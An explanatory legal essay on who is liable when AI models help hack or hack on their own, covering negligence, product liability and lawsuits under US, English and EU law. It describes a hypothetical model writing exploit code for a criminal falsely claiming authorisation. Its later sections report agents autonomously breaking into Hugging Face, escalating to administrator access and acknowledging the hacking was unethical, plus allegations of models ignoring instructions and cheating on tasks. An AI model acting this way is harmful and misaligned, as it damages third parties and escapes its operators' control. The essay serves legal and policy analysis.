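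Suppose a criminal opens an account to use a hosted model and claims to be testing a retailer's website with the owner's permission. The model finds a flaw and writes a program to exploit it. The criminal steals customer records, corrupts the order database and takes the online shop offline for a week. The retailer spends $1.2 million on investigators and repairs, loses $1.5 million in profit and pays its customers $300,000. It never finds the criminal, so it sues the developer, which also runs the model, for $3 million.

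The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, won't help. It lets some victims sue the intruder, but it rules out claims for negligent design of software. The retailer therefore has to rely on the general law of negligence, which judges have developed case by case. It must show that:

1. the developer owed it a duty of care;
2. the developer breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care;
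3. the break-in would not have happened otherwise;
4. the criminal's own decision does not relieve the developer of liability;
5. the law compensates this kind of loss.

The developer only has to defeat one of these points to win.

The retailer has a better chance of establishing a duty of care in the United States than in England. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that US law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property that their activities foreseeably put at risk. The retailer doesn't need a contract with the developer for this duty to apply. But each state has its own version of the law, and courts had decided few if any cases about general-purpose models when the article appeared.

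The fullest guidance for England comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. In July 2026 it published a legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement isn't binding, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

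The UKJT thinks that the maker of a specialised tool may owe a duty of care to people whom its errors could hurt. It thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe one when the harm comes from a use the developer could not foresee. Break-ins are easy to foresee, but the retailer could still struggle to show that the developer owed it a duty. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that English courts are very reluctant to recognise a duty to an indeterminate group of people, and a developer whose model can help with hacking puts almost every business with a website at risk.

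### Was it careless to omit the safeguard?

To decide whether a defendant took reasonable care, American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand put this into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the size of the loss. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the useful comparison is between the cost and the reduction in expected loss.

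Suppose the developer could have spent $2 million a year on staff to check customers who say they are security testers. Without these checks, there is a 2% chance each year that criminals will use the model for a wave of break-ins that costs victims a total of $500 million. With the checks, the chance is 1%.

Expected loss without the checks: 0.02 × $500 million = $10 million

Expected loss with the checks: 0.01 × $500 million = $5 million

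The checks cost $2 million and reduce expected loss by $5 million, so omitting them looks negligent. But fairly small changes in the assumptions can alter that conclusion.

| Assumption | Expected loss avoided each year | Total cost each year | Does the omission look negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $5 million | $2 million | Yes |
| The checks cut the chance only to 1.7% | $1.5 million | $2 million | No |
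| The loss would be $150 million | $1.5 million | $2 million | No |
| 70% of the attacks prevented would go ahead with another model | $1.5 million | $2 million | No |
| The checks also cost honest testers $4 million in delayed work | $5 million | $6 million | No |

The last row matters because safeguards often obstruct defenders as well as attackers. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers, partly because negligence can take account of the benefits a risky activity brings to other people.

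In a real case, nobody would know the probabilities this precisely. The chance of going ten years without a disaster is 82% if the yearly risk is 2%, and 90% if it is 1%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore barely help anyone tell which figure is right, and developers replace their models long before then. Tests against known attacks don't settle which figure is right either.

The developer also holds most of the evidence. A memo from one of its engineers putting the risk at 2%, for example, would be extremely useful to the retailer. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, even though society depends heavily on developers to discover them. This is one reason the article argues for regulation in addition to liability.

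Courts therefore rely on other evidence of what reasonable care requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence. If any of the six companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord fell short of the minimum standards due under it, victims could use that failure as evidence against them. Meeting low standards wouldn't necessarily protect the companies. In 1932 Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for not carrying working radios, although most of the industry did without them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

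Ramakrishnan proposes making breach easier to prove. If a model behaves much as a human criminal would, or clearly falls short of what people can legitimately expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. It is unclear how much this would help the retailer, because a human consultant who knowingly helped with the break-in would be an accomplice, but one who believed the story about an authorised test might have done nothing wrong.

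### Would the break-in have happened anyway?

The retailer next has to prove that it would have avoided the loss if the developer had taken care. Lawyers call this the "but for" test. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the victim of an AI-assisted theft may never discover that AI was involved. The retailer's logs might show what the intruder did but not which model the intruder used.

Even with a full transcript, the retailer has to show what the criminal would have done without the model's help. Suppose the checks had a 60% chance of keeping this criminal from using the model. Suppose also that a criminal who failed the checks would still have had a 50% chance of breaking in, with an open-weight model or with no model at all. The chance that the checks would have saved the retailer is then

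0.6 × 0.5 = 30%

A civil court normally asks whether a claim is more likely true than not. If there was a 30% chance that the checks would have prevented the retailer's loss, the retailer recovers nothing, rather than 30% of the loss. In a hundred such cases, the checks would have saved about thirty retailers, but no retailer could prove that it was one of the thirty.

English courts have some ways around such gaps. A&O Shearman reports that the UKJT thinks a court could draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records contributed to the uncertainty. It is unclear whether a court would do so if a provider deleted its logs after 30 days to protect customers' privacy. Experts could also run simulations to compare a model's behaviour with and without a safeguard. Simulations would help with the 60% but not with the 50%, which depends on the criminal's skill and determination.

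In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), a case about workers whom several employers had exposed to asbestos, the House of Lords went further. Scientists could not establish which employer's asbestos had caused the disease, so the judges accepted proof that an employer had materially increased the risk. English courts have not applied this approach outside personal injury. The retailer would need them to do so, and the UKJT notes that some people think they should.

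### The criminal's own decision

The developer will argue that the criminal, not the developer, decided to attack the retailer. Lawyers ask whether such an intervening act breaks the chain of causation between the defendant's carelessness and the harm.

In the United States, the modern trend is not to hold defendants liable for unforeseeable misuse. AI developers will find it hard to claim that misuse was unforeseeable, because they publish long reports about criminals who use their models. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that many courts will hear claims over at least some kinds of misuse and let the jury decide whether the developer took enough care. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. States differ widely on the liability of gun manufacturers, and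 they may differ as much on that of AI developers.

The UKJT is more doubtful about claims like the retailer's. It compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, which knows that some customers will stab people but isn't normally liable when one does. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the criminal's independent decision is usually enough to break the chain of causation. The UKJT says a developer or deployer may still be liable if the AI was "obviously dangerous", or if they had the power to prevent the misuse and failed to use it when they should have. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes a further condition, that the more general-purpose the AI is, "the more extreme the circumstances would have to be".

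A company that sold anybody with a credit card a model specially trained for hacking might come under the first exception. The UKJT says it is "not impossible" that a developer could be responsible for creating a source of danger, though it expects such cases to be rare. English judges have at least been willing to consider similar arguments. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), the Court of Appeal allowed a claim to proceed against a company that had sold a ship for scrap, knowing it would probably go to Bangladesh, where shipbreaking was very dangerous.

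A&O Shearman doubts that the knife comparison is as strong as the UKJT suggests, because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage. A knife maker also has no contact with its product after the sale, and a computer maker, to use Google's comparison, normally can't see what its customers type. But the provider of a hosted model processes every request and can refuse it, which brings the retailer's case closer to the second exception than a case about a knife or an open-weight model that the criminal had downloaded would be.

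The result may then depend on what the provider knew. If its detector had flagged the criminal's account, the provider could reply that most flagged customers are innocent. If a human reviewer had confirmed the attack and the provider left the account open for eleven days, that defence would be much weaker. If the provider had done no monitoring, it would not have known about the attack, and the retailer would have to argue that the provider should have been monitoring.

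These rules may give companies a reason to look less carefully for risks. The UKJT suggests, for example, that a company that issues software updates to deal with risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care. A&O Shearman finds this surprising but doubts it will discourage updates, since a company that issues none will face more accidents and could breach a duty it owes anyway.

The argument about the criminal's decision doesn't apply when an agent attacks someone without instructions. The UKJT considers liability "highly likely" then, unless such acts were unforeseeable. But the question is legally untested, as Digital Journal's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) notes about OpenAI's agents.

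### Which losses count?

Even if the retailer proved all of this, it could still recover little. Courts in both countries are reluctant to make a careless stranger pay for purely financial losses, as opposed to injury or damaged property. Lost profits, investigators' fees and payments to customers are mostly financial. The corrupted database might count as damaged property, but this is debatable. Ransoms raise the same difficulty and can be large. According to CSIS's *Who Pays?*, the casino company Caesars paid hackers $15 million in 2023, and the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges paid $19 million in 2026.

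Ramakrishnan argues that courts should widen the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Without a change like this, negligence law will offer very little to most businesses that hackers attack, even if they can prove that the developer's safeguards were inadequate.

The retailer's own conduct could also reduce its damages. If it had known about the flaw in its website for a month without fixing it, and a court put 40% of the blame on it, its $3 million would fall to $1.8 million. In English law, such contributory negligence can reduce a claim but never defeat it. Most US states also reduce damages in proportion to fault, though many of these bar claimants who were mainly to blame. A few other states bar claimants who were at fault at all. What counts as a prompt repair is also changing. The UPS chief said at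 Reuters NEXT that taking seven days to fix a flaw might once have been acceptable but is now far too long.

### A duty to protect the victim

The retailer could also argue that the developer should have warned it. People generally have no legal duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime, but certain relationships create exceptions. The best-known exception for therapists comes from the California case *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976).

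Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians notified the campus police, who questioned Poddar and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. The California Supreme Court held that when therapists determine, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, they must take reasonable care to protect that person. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, reports that 29 US states now impose such a duty, 17 allow therapists to warn but don't require it, and four do neither.

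Lior argues that AI companies should have a limited version of therapists' duty to warn. Like therapists, these companies may learn that somebody is dangerous when nobody else knows. They also owe their users less confidentiality than a therapist owes a patient, so a warning would conflict less with their other obligations. Many already have software that flags dangerous conversations, and a duty that applied only to flagged conversations wouldn't require staff to read the rest.

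OpenAI had such a warning before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025 it suspended the ChatGPT account of a user whose conversations had alarmed it. Staff considered telling the police but decided the conversations did not meet the company's threshold, which required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm. On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed eight people and then died by suicide. Lior considers this a relatively easy case for a duty, because software had flagged the conversations and people had reviewed them.

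The case still shows how hard it would be to define the duty. Even trained therapists are bad at predicting violence, and an AI company's reviewers have less training and far more people to assess. Violent talk is common online, so if the threshold for reporting were low, most reports to the police would be false alarms. Often there is no named victim to warn. A broad duty could also encourage companies to monitor all their users, or to monitor none if they are liable only for what they know. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defence.

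A US lawsuit raises a related question about protecting the user. In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged his son to take his own life. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. The father claims negligence and defective design, so the court could decide the case without ruling on whether *Tarasoff* applies to AI companies. It is also less obvious whom Google should have warned, because the potential victim was the user.

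The retailer has a better argument than many victims of violence in one respect, because the criminal typed its name into the model and the developer could tell whom to contact. But *Tarasoff* is about physical violence. A court would have to extend the duty from therapists to AI companies, and from threats against people to threats against a business's computers.

### When is a model a defective product?

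Product liability law focuses more on the product's safety than on the company's conduct. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) describes the three kinds of defect that US law recognises.

| Kind of defect | Traditional example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing: the item differs from its blueprint | A drink bottle with a crack in the glass explodes | A provider accidentally releases a model with its safety filter switched off |
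| Design: the blueprint itself is unreasonably dangerous | A car's fuel tank bursts in minor collisions | A developer omits a cheap and effective safeguard |
| Warning: the maker doesn't disclose a risk that users can't easily see | A drug's label omits a serious side effect | A developer doesn't tell deployers that text in an email can trigger payments |

Liability for manufacturing defects is strict, meaning that the company pays even if it took all reasonable care. For design defects, most courts weigh a design's risks against its benefits, and some require the victim to identify a reasonable alternative. The retailer would point to the same model with the checks added. The court would then compare the cost of the checks with the expected harm they would prevent, as in the Hand formula, so the retailer would still have to argue about probabilities in a product liability claim.

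The retailer would also have to persuade the court that a hosted model is a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found few decisions about software, and most of those treated it as a product only when it was part of a physical object. Sharkey thinks courts should instead ask whether something exposes society to grave and widespread harm, which would bring AI within product liability law.

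Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. Her claims included negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

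Sharkey also suggests that a developer could be liable for dangers that other people add to its product. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that makers of ship equipment could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others had added. Sharkey suggests the ruling might apply to a developer that learns people are retraining its image generator to make sexual images of children. But the ruling covered equipment that needed the added part to work, and dangers that arose in its intended use. A model doesn't need a criminal's instructions to work, so the decision is weak support for the retailer.

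In Britain, strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 is likely to cover AI only as part of a physical product. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, is reviewing this.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly including software, whether installed or used over the internet. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract.

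The retailer, however, could not claim under the directive, because only individuals can. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not property used only for work or data used professionally. The retailer's customers would also have difficulty claiming, since the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as money that fraudsters took using the stolen records.

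The directive is likely to be more useful when someone attacks an AI system than when someone misuses one. Suppose a hacker exploits a flaw in a family's AI assistant and deletes their photographs. The family could argue that the assistant lacked the security they were entitled to expect. Under the directive, the hacker's role wouldn't reduce the company's liability to them. By contrast, a model that helps a criminal attack a stranger may be safe for the person using it, and a court would have to decide how much protection the stranger was entitled to expect.

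### Deployers and their contracts

Suppose the criminal had used a website-testing product that a small firm built on the developer's model. The retailer could also sue the firm. Under English law, the retailer might have a better chance against the firm than against the developer, because a company that sells a specialised tool can more easily foresee how people will use it. A firm that never checked whether its customers owned the websites they tested would struggle to defend itself.

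The firm might then try to recover the money from the developer, and their contract would largely decide whether it could. Suppose the firm owes the retailer $3 million, but the developer's terms limit any claim to the $50,000 the firm paid in fees that year. The firm would have to pay the other $2.95 million itself. A&O Shearman describes such companies as the "squeezed middle", because they may be unable to pass their liability on to a larger supplier.

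These terms don't bind the retailer, which never agreed to them. A disclaimer can protect a developer against claims by its own customers, but usually not against claims by strangers. Even between parties to a contract, English law doesn't let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and other exclusions in standard terms must be reasonable.

Employers can also be liable when their staff misuse AI, as the wholesaler's clerk did with the fake bank messages. According to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system's conduct, because the system isn't a legal person. But an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's wrongful use of AI, even if the employer wasn't careless. The cheated customers would have to show that the fraud was closely connected with the clerk's job.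 Their case would be stronger if the clerk's duties included writing to them about payments.

### Section 230 and free speech

American developers have two further defences, both of which depend on treating a model's output as speech. Schneier (2026) explains in *AI and Liability* that a phone company was traditionally not liable for what its customers said, while a newspaper was liable for what it printed. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, gives websites protection closer to a phone company's by barring courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.

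In the retailer's case, the criminal provided the requests but the model wrote the program that exploited the flaw. Section 230 doesn't protect a company from claims over material it helped to create, even in part. A developer could argue that the model only rearranges what other people have written, or that the criminal was the real author. These arguments would be more convincing if the model had only repeated the criminal's text. In June 2026, a German court considering a similar question held Google liable for its AI search summaries because they were an expression of the company's own business activities. The court also rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves.

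The other defence relies on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Stanford University's AI research institute, HAI, notes that if the amendment protects AI output, it will be harder to hold developers and deployers liable under several laws. The judge in the Garcia case was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech. The defence is stronger when a chatbot discusses politics or gives an opinion than when it writes a program to break into a particular shop's website, because American courts don't protect speech that is an integral part of a crime.

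Developers may also rely on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack sued social media companies for aiding the group responsible. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the companies had offered the group the same service as everyone else and had not consciously taken part in the attack. The ruling makes it hard for the retailer to sue the developer for aiding the criminal. It doesn't prevent a negligence claim, which alleges that the developer was careless, not that it knowingly helped.

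## Who answers when an agent attacks without being told to?

In July 2026, agents from an OpenAI test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, though no employee had chosen the victim or asked for an attack. In most misuse cases, investigators know that somebody meant harm but can't find out who. In this case, the agents are known to be OpenAI's, two long reports describe what they did, and the company is subject to American courts and can afford to pay. The difficulty is choosing a standard to judge the company by, because hacking laws punish people who decide to enter somebody else's computer, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have decided to do that.

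### What happened in July

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises a later lawsuit alleging that OpenAI used an internal research model without the filters meant to keep its models away from high-risk hacking. On 10 and 11 July, agents from the test broke into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information that would help them with a task. They obtained confidential data, including login credentials for live systems. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold in one part of the network to administrator access across several clusters of computers.

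Hugging Face and OpenAI separately noticed signs of trouble, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and the testing organisation METR published an independent one. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports METR's finding that more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents carried out the attack.

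Other companies soon disclosed similar incidents. Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that Anthropic's models hacked three organisations during tests, a Meta model hacked one company, and Google disclosed a comparable incident.

### What federal prosecutors would have to prove

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to show that the accused knew at the time what made the access unauthorised. This is usually easy with a human hacker, because someone who logs in with a stolen password knows it belongs to someone else. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta describe the break-ins as accidental results of testing, and no public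 evidence shows that an employee directed one.

Some former prosecutors think a case is still possible. Michael Zweiback, who led the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department has laws it can use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". He said prosecutors would have to consider making an example of the company if an escaped agent caused substantial damage. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared such a company to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could.

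The Act mentions recklessness only in connection with damage. One of its offences covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage there. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the access was intentional. Failing to contain an agent or isolate a test may well be reckless, but neither failure amounts to intentional unauthorised access.

Elimu Kajunju, a cybersecurity lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents hacked somebody could plausibly say it didn't know they might. In Kajunju's view, a company that keeps testing the same way after a second, third or fourth incident is acting knowingly.

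The argument becomes stronger with repetition, but it has a gap. Suppose a company knows that one test in a thousand will end in a break-in somewhere, and it runs 5,000 tests. The chance of at least one break-in is

1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99%

The manager who approves a whole programme of tests can be almost certain that somebody will be hacked during it, even though a hack is very unlikely in any single test. Criminal courts have generally been reluctant to treat near-certainty about a whole programme as intent. For example, a construction firm that builds towers for decades can expect a fatal accident eventually, but prosecutors do not charge it with intentional killing when one happens.

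Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the reports on the break-in would read like an indictment containing a confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" throughout. Under US law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, because the employee's intent counts as the company's. Some of the agents' written reasoning would be damning if it came from an employee. One agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking", and others recognised that their actions were unethical.

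However, an agent is not an employee. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, accepts that an agent may act intentionally but thinks its intent would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". Another old rule makes people guilty of crimes they commit through somebody innocent, for example by tricking a child into carrying stolen goods. That rule would help to convict a criminal who sent an agent to rob a bank's customers, but not OpenAI, because the person using the innocent party has to intend the crime.

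Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the present Act. Current officials sound no more eager to prosecute. At a congressional hearing in September, FBI director Kash Patel called autonomous attacks "the new frontier", but said the bureau should go after people who create rogue models intending to commit a crime, and should not punish people who lawfully create something that a criminal then changes. The Hugging Face break-in fits neither description, because OpenAI did not build the models for crime and no outsider had altered them. Attorney General Todd Blanche said only that the Justice Department would investigate anyone in AI who broke the criminal law. As of late September, the FBI had not announced an investigation into any of the break-ins.

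The White House has also focused on deliberate crime. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), a June 2026 executive order directed the Justice Department to prioritize cases against people who use agents for criminal purposes.

On the public evidence, a federal charge against OpenAI would probably fail. An email showing that an employee saw the agents inside Hugging Face and let them continue would change that. Hugging Face would also have to prove intent if it sued under the Act, because victims can claim compensation only from someone who has violated the Act. A negligence claim wouldn't require intent, but Hugging Face would still have to overcome the usual limits on recovering financial losses.

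### A nonprofit sues

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Hugging Face had not sued by the end of that month. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called Hugging Face the obvious plaintiff and attributed its inaction to "structural reasons". OpenAI had said in July that it was working with Hugging Face to review the incident, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). That collaboration may have made a lawsuit less attractive to Hugging Face.

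LASST combines three California laws:

1. The state's computer crime law forbids anyone to access a computer "knowingly and without permission", or to cause somebody else to do so. LASST alleges that OpenAI did this, took data and introduced malicious code.
2. The Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs sue over business practices that break other laws. LASST needs it because the computer crime law gives a right to sue only to the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data.
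3. A law in force since January 2026 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The third law prevents OpenAI from blaming its agents, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Knowledge is part of the offence, and OpenAI can deny it without mentioning autonomy. The law also concerns harm to the plaintiff, and the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST.

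LASST alleges that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face. This timing may be LASST's best evidence of knowledge because, if the allegation is true, somebody at OpenAI knew that agents had already gone beyond their limits. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports a similar allegation, that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. A judge might accept this as knowledge that the agents would probably attack someone, although OpenAI could have known that agents had misbehaved on its own machines without knowing that they would enter another company's.

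OpenAI can also argue that LASST isn't entitled to sue. A private party suing under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators, other organisations and the public about the incident instead of working on other projects. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can sue if it spends staff time responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, provided the time didn't go into preparing the lawsuit. The court will have to decide whether LASST's three briefings about a break-in that targeted someone else meet that test.

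LASST wants its legal fees and a court order forbidding OpenAI to access other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through agents. It isn't asking for damages, which private plaintiffs cannot get under this law. If OpenAI broke the order, it could be in contempt of court. But the proposed order covers only access that OpenAI "knowingly" obtains or causes, so another accident might not breach it.

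OpenAI called Hugging Face "a serious incident" and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November. This appears to be the first suit by a US state over the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Bonta doesn't have to show that the state lost money, and his two main claims depend less on proving that OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's computers.

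The first is public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that substantially and unreasonably interferes with rights the whole community shares, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. Bonta argues that OpenAI endangers the public, institutions and critical infrastructure by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). On this theory, the nuisance is how OpenAI develops models, and the break-in is evidence of the danger.

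American courts disagree about how far public nuisance law extends beyond roads and rivers. In 2017 a California appeals court applied it to companies that promoted lead paint for use inside homes, because they had known of the danger. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to a company's marketing of opioids, partly because it considered product regulation a job for legislators. The California ruling helps Bonta, especially if documents show that OpenAI's managers understood the risk. But the paint was already on the walls of many homes, whereas the July attack had one main victim, so Bonta has to persuade the court that the danger of further attacks is itself a harm to the community. He described the break-in as one of 80 known incidents involving "loss of control", though reports of his remarks don't describe the other 79.

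The second claim is that OpenAI deceived the public. Bonta contrasts its promises about safety with models that, he alleges, ignore instructions, cheat on tasks and attack third parties. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can win by showing that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, without proving intent. The court would compare what the company said with what it knew or did. Courts are much more used to this than to deciding what an agent intended. OpenAI could still argue that general statements about caring for safety are too vague to be false.

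Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from the practices he calls risky. The penalties can reach $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of the 700 attacking agents, the maximum would be $1.75 million, a small sum for OpenAI. The deception claim could cost the company more than the break-in that led to it, because the court could count each misleading communication separately. California courts did so in a case about pelvic mesh implants, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson.

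A court order requiring the company to change its practices might matter more than either sum, because a judge would have to spell out what safe testing requires. But judges are not experts in safe testing, and one company's settlement or court order would not bind its competitors.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also listed the steps it had taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and setting up a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. The first point is a weak defence, because a court can find a whole industry's precautions inadequate, as Judge Hand did with the tugboats that had no working radios. The second raises a wider problem, because LASST built much of its complaint from the reports that OpenAI and METR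 published. If publishing such reports mainly gives plaintiffs evidence, other companies will publish less unless the law requires them to report.

Neither suit appeared to have led to a ruling by early December 2026, and the factual claims in both remain allegations.

### Other states

Fifteen state attorneys general have sent OpenAI a joint letter about the break-in. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they believe the company may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. They want it to preserve all relevant records, protect employees from retaliation for reporting wrongdoing, and stop the tests until it can show they are safe. The demand for records may be the most useful, because any case about what OpenAI knew will depend on its internal messages.

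Florida, one of the fifteen, was already suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) reports that the June complaint includes claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. On 28 September, Florida asked in that case for a temporary order against developing models without independent oversight.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make both the operators and the developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. OpenAI was both the operator and the developer in the July tests.

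葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes a US Senate bill on liability for AI agents. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it had no reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could both bring cases.

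Hawley's own summary was simpler. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he wanted to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The difference between the two descriptions could decide a case, because a reckless person sees a serious risk and ignores it, while a person who "should have known" may never have noticed it. "Should have known" is the standard of negligence, and American law seldom imprisons people for negligence alone. The choice of standard matters all the more because Murphy has said that executives could face prison if their products cause harm.

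| Law | Who can bring a case | What the company must have known or intended | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, criminal charge | Federal prosecutors | It intended the access and knew the facts that made it unauthorised | Fines, prison for individuals |
| California's computer crime law, through the Unfair Competition Law | LASST, if the court accepts it as a plaintiff | It knowingly accessed the computers or caused the access | Court order |
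| Public nuisance | California | It knew of the hazard, if the court follows the lead paint case | Court order |
| Deception under the Unfair Competition Law | California | No intent, if its statements were likely to mislead | Court order, civil penalties |
| Hawley–Murphy bill, operators | Federal and state attorneys general | Knowledge or recklessness, depending on the description | Criminal and civil liability |
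| Hawley–Murphy bill, developers | Federal and state attorneys general | It knew or should have known that the agent could hack | Criminal and civil liability |

The developer's rule would make a case like Hugging Face much easier to bring. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its models might be able to hack, since it was testing them for that ability. The dispute would then be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, which security experts can judge from configuration files and logs without determining anyone's state of mind.

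For many other developers, the knowledge requirement would hardly limit liability. Most capable models can now find at least simple flaws, so nearly every developer "should have known" that its agent could hack, and liability would depend almost entirely on the word "reasonable". That word would be particularly hard to apply to open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards. The operator's rule has the opposite weakness. The Australian who asked an assistant to move him up a waiting list for a fitness class was its operator, but he had little reason to expect it to cancel a stranger's booking. He would probably escape liability, as he should, and the stranger would have to seek a remedy from the developer.

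Bailey doubts that rewriting the Act would solve the problem, because such laws are supposed to treat all technologies alike. Ohm also thinks criminal law has a role, but he told the senators that ordinary civil law can adapt to agents and that Congress should adopt strict liability for developers. Most of the other Republicans at the hearing were more concerned about falling behind China.

Even if Congress passed the bill, prosecutors couldn't use its new offences against OpenAI for the July break-in, because the US Constitution forbids punishing people under a criminal law that did not exist when they acted.

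## What security and reporting duties does the law impose?

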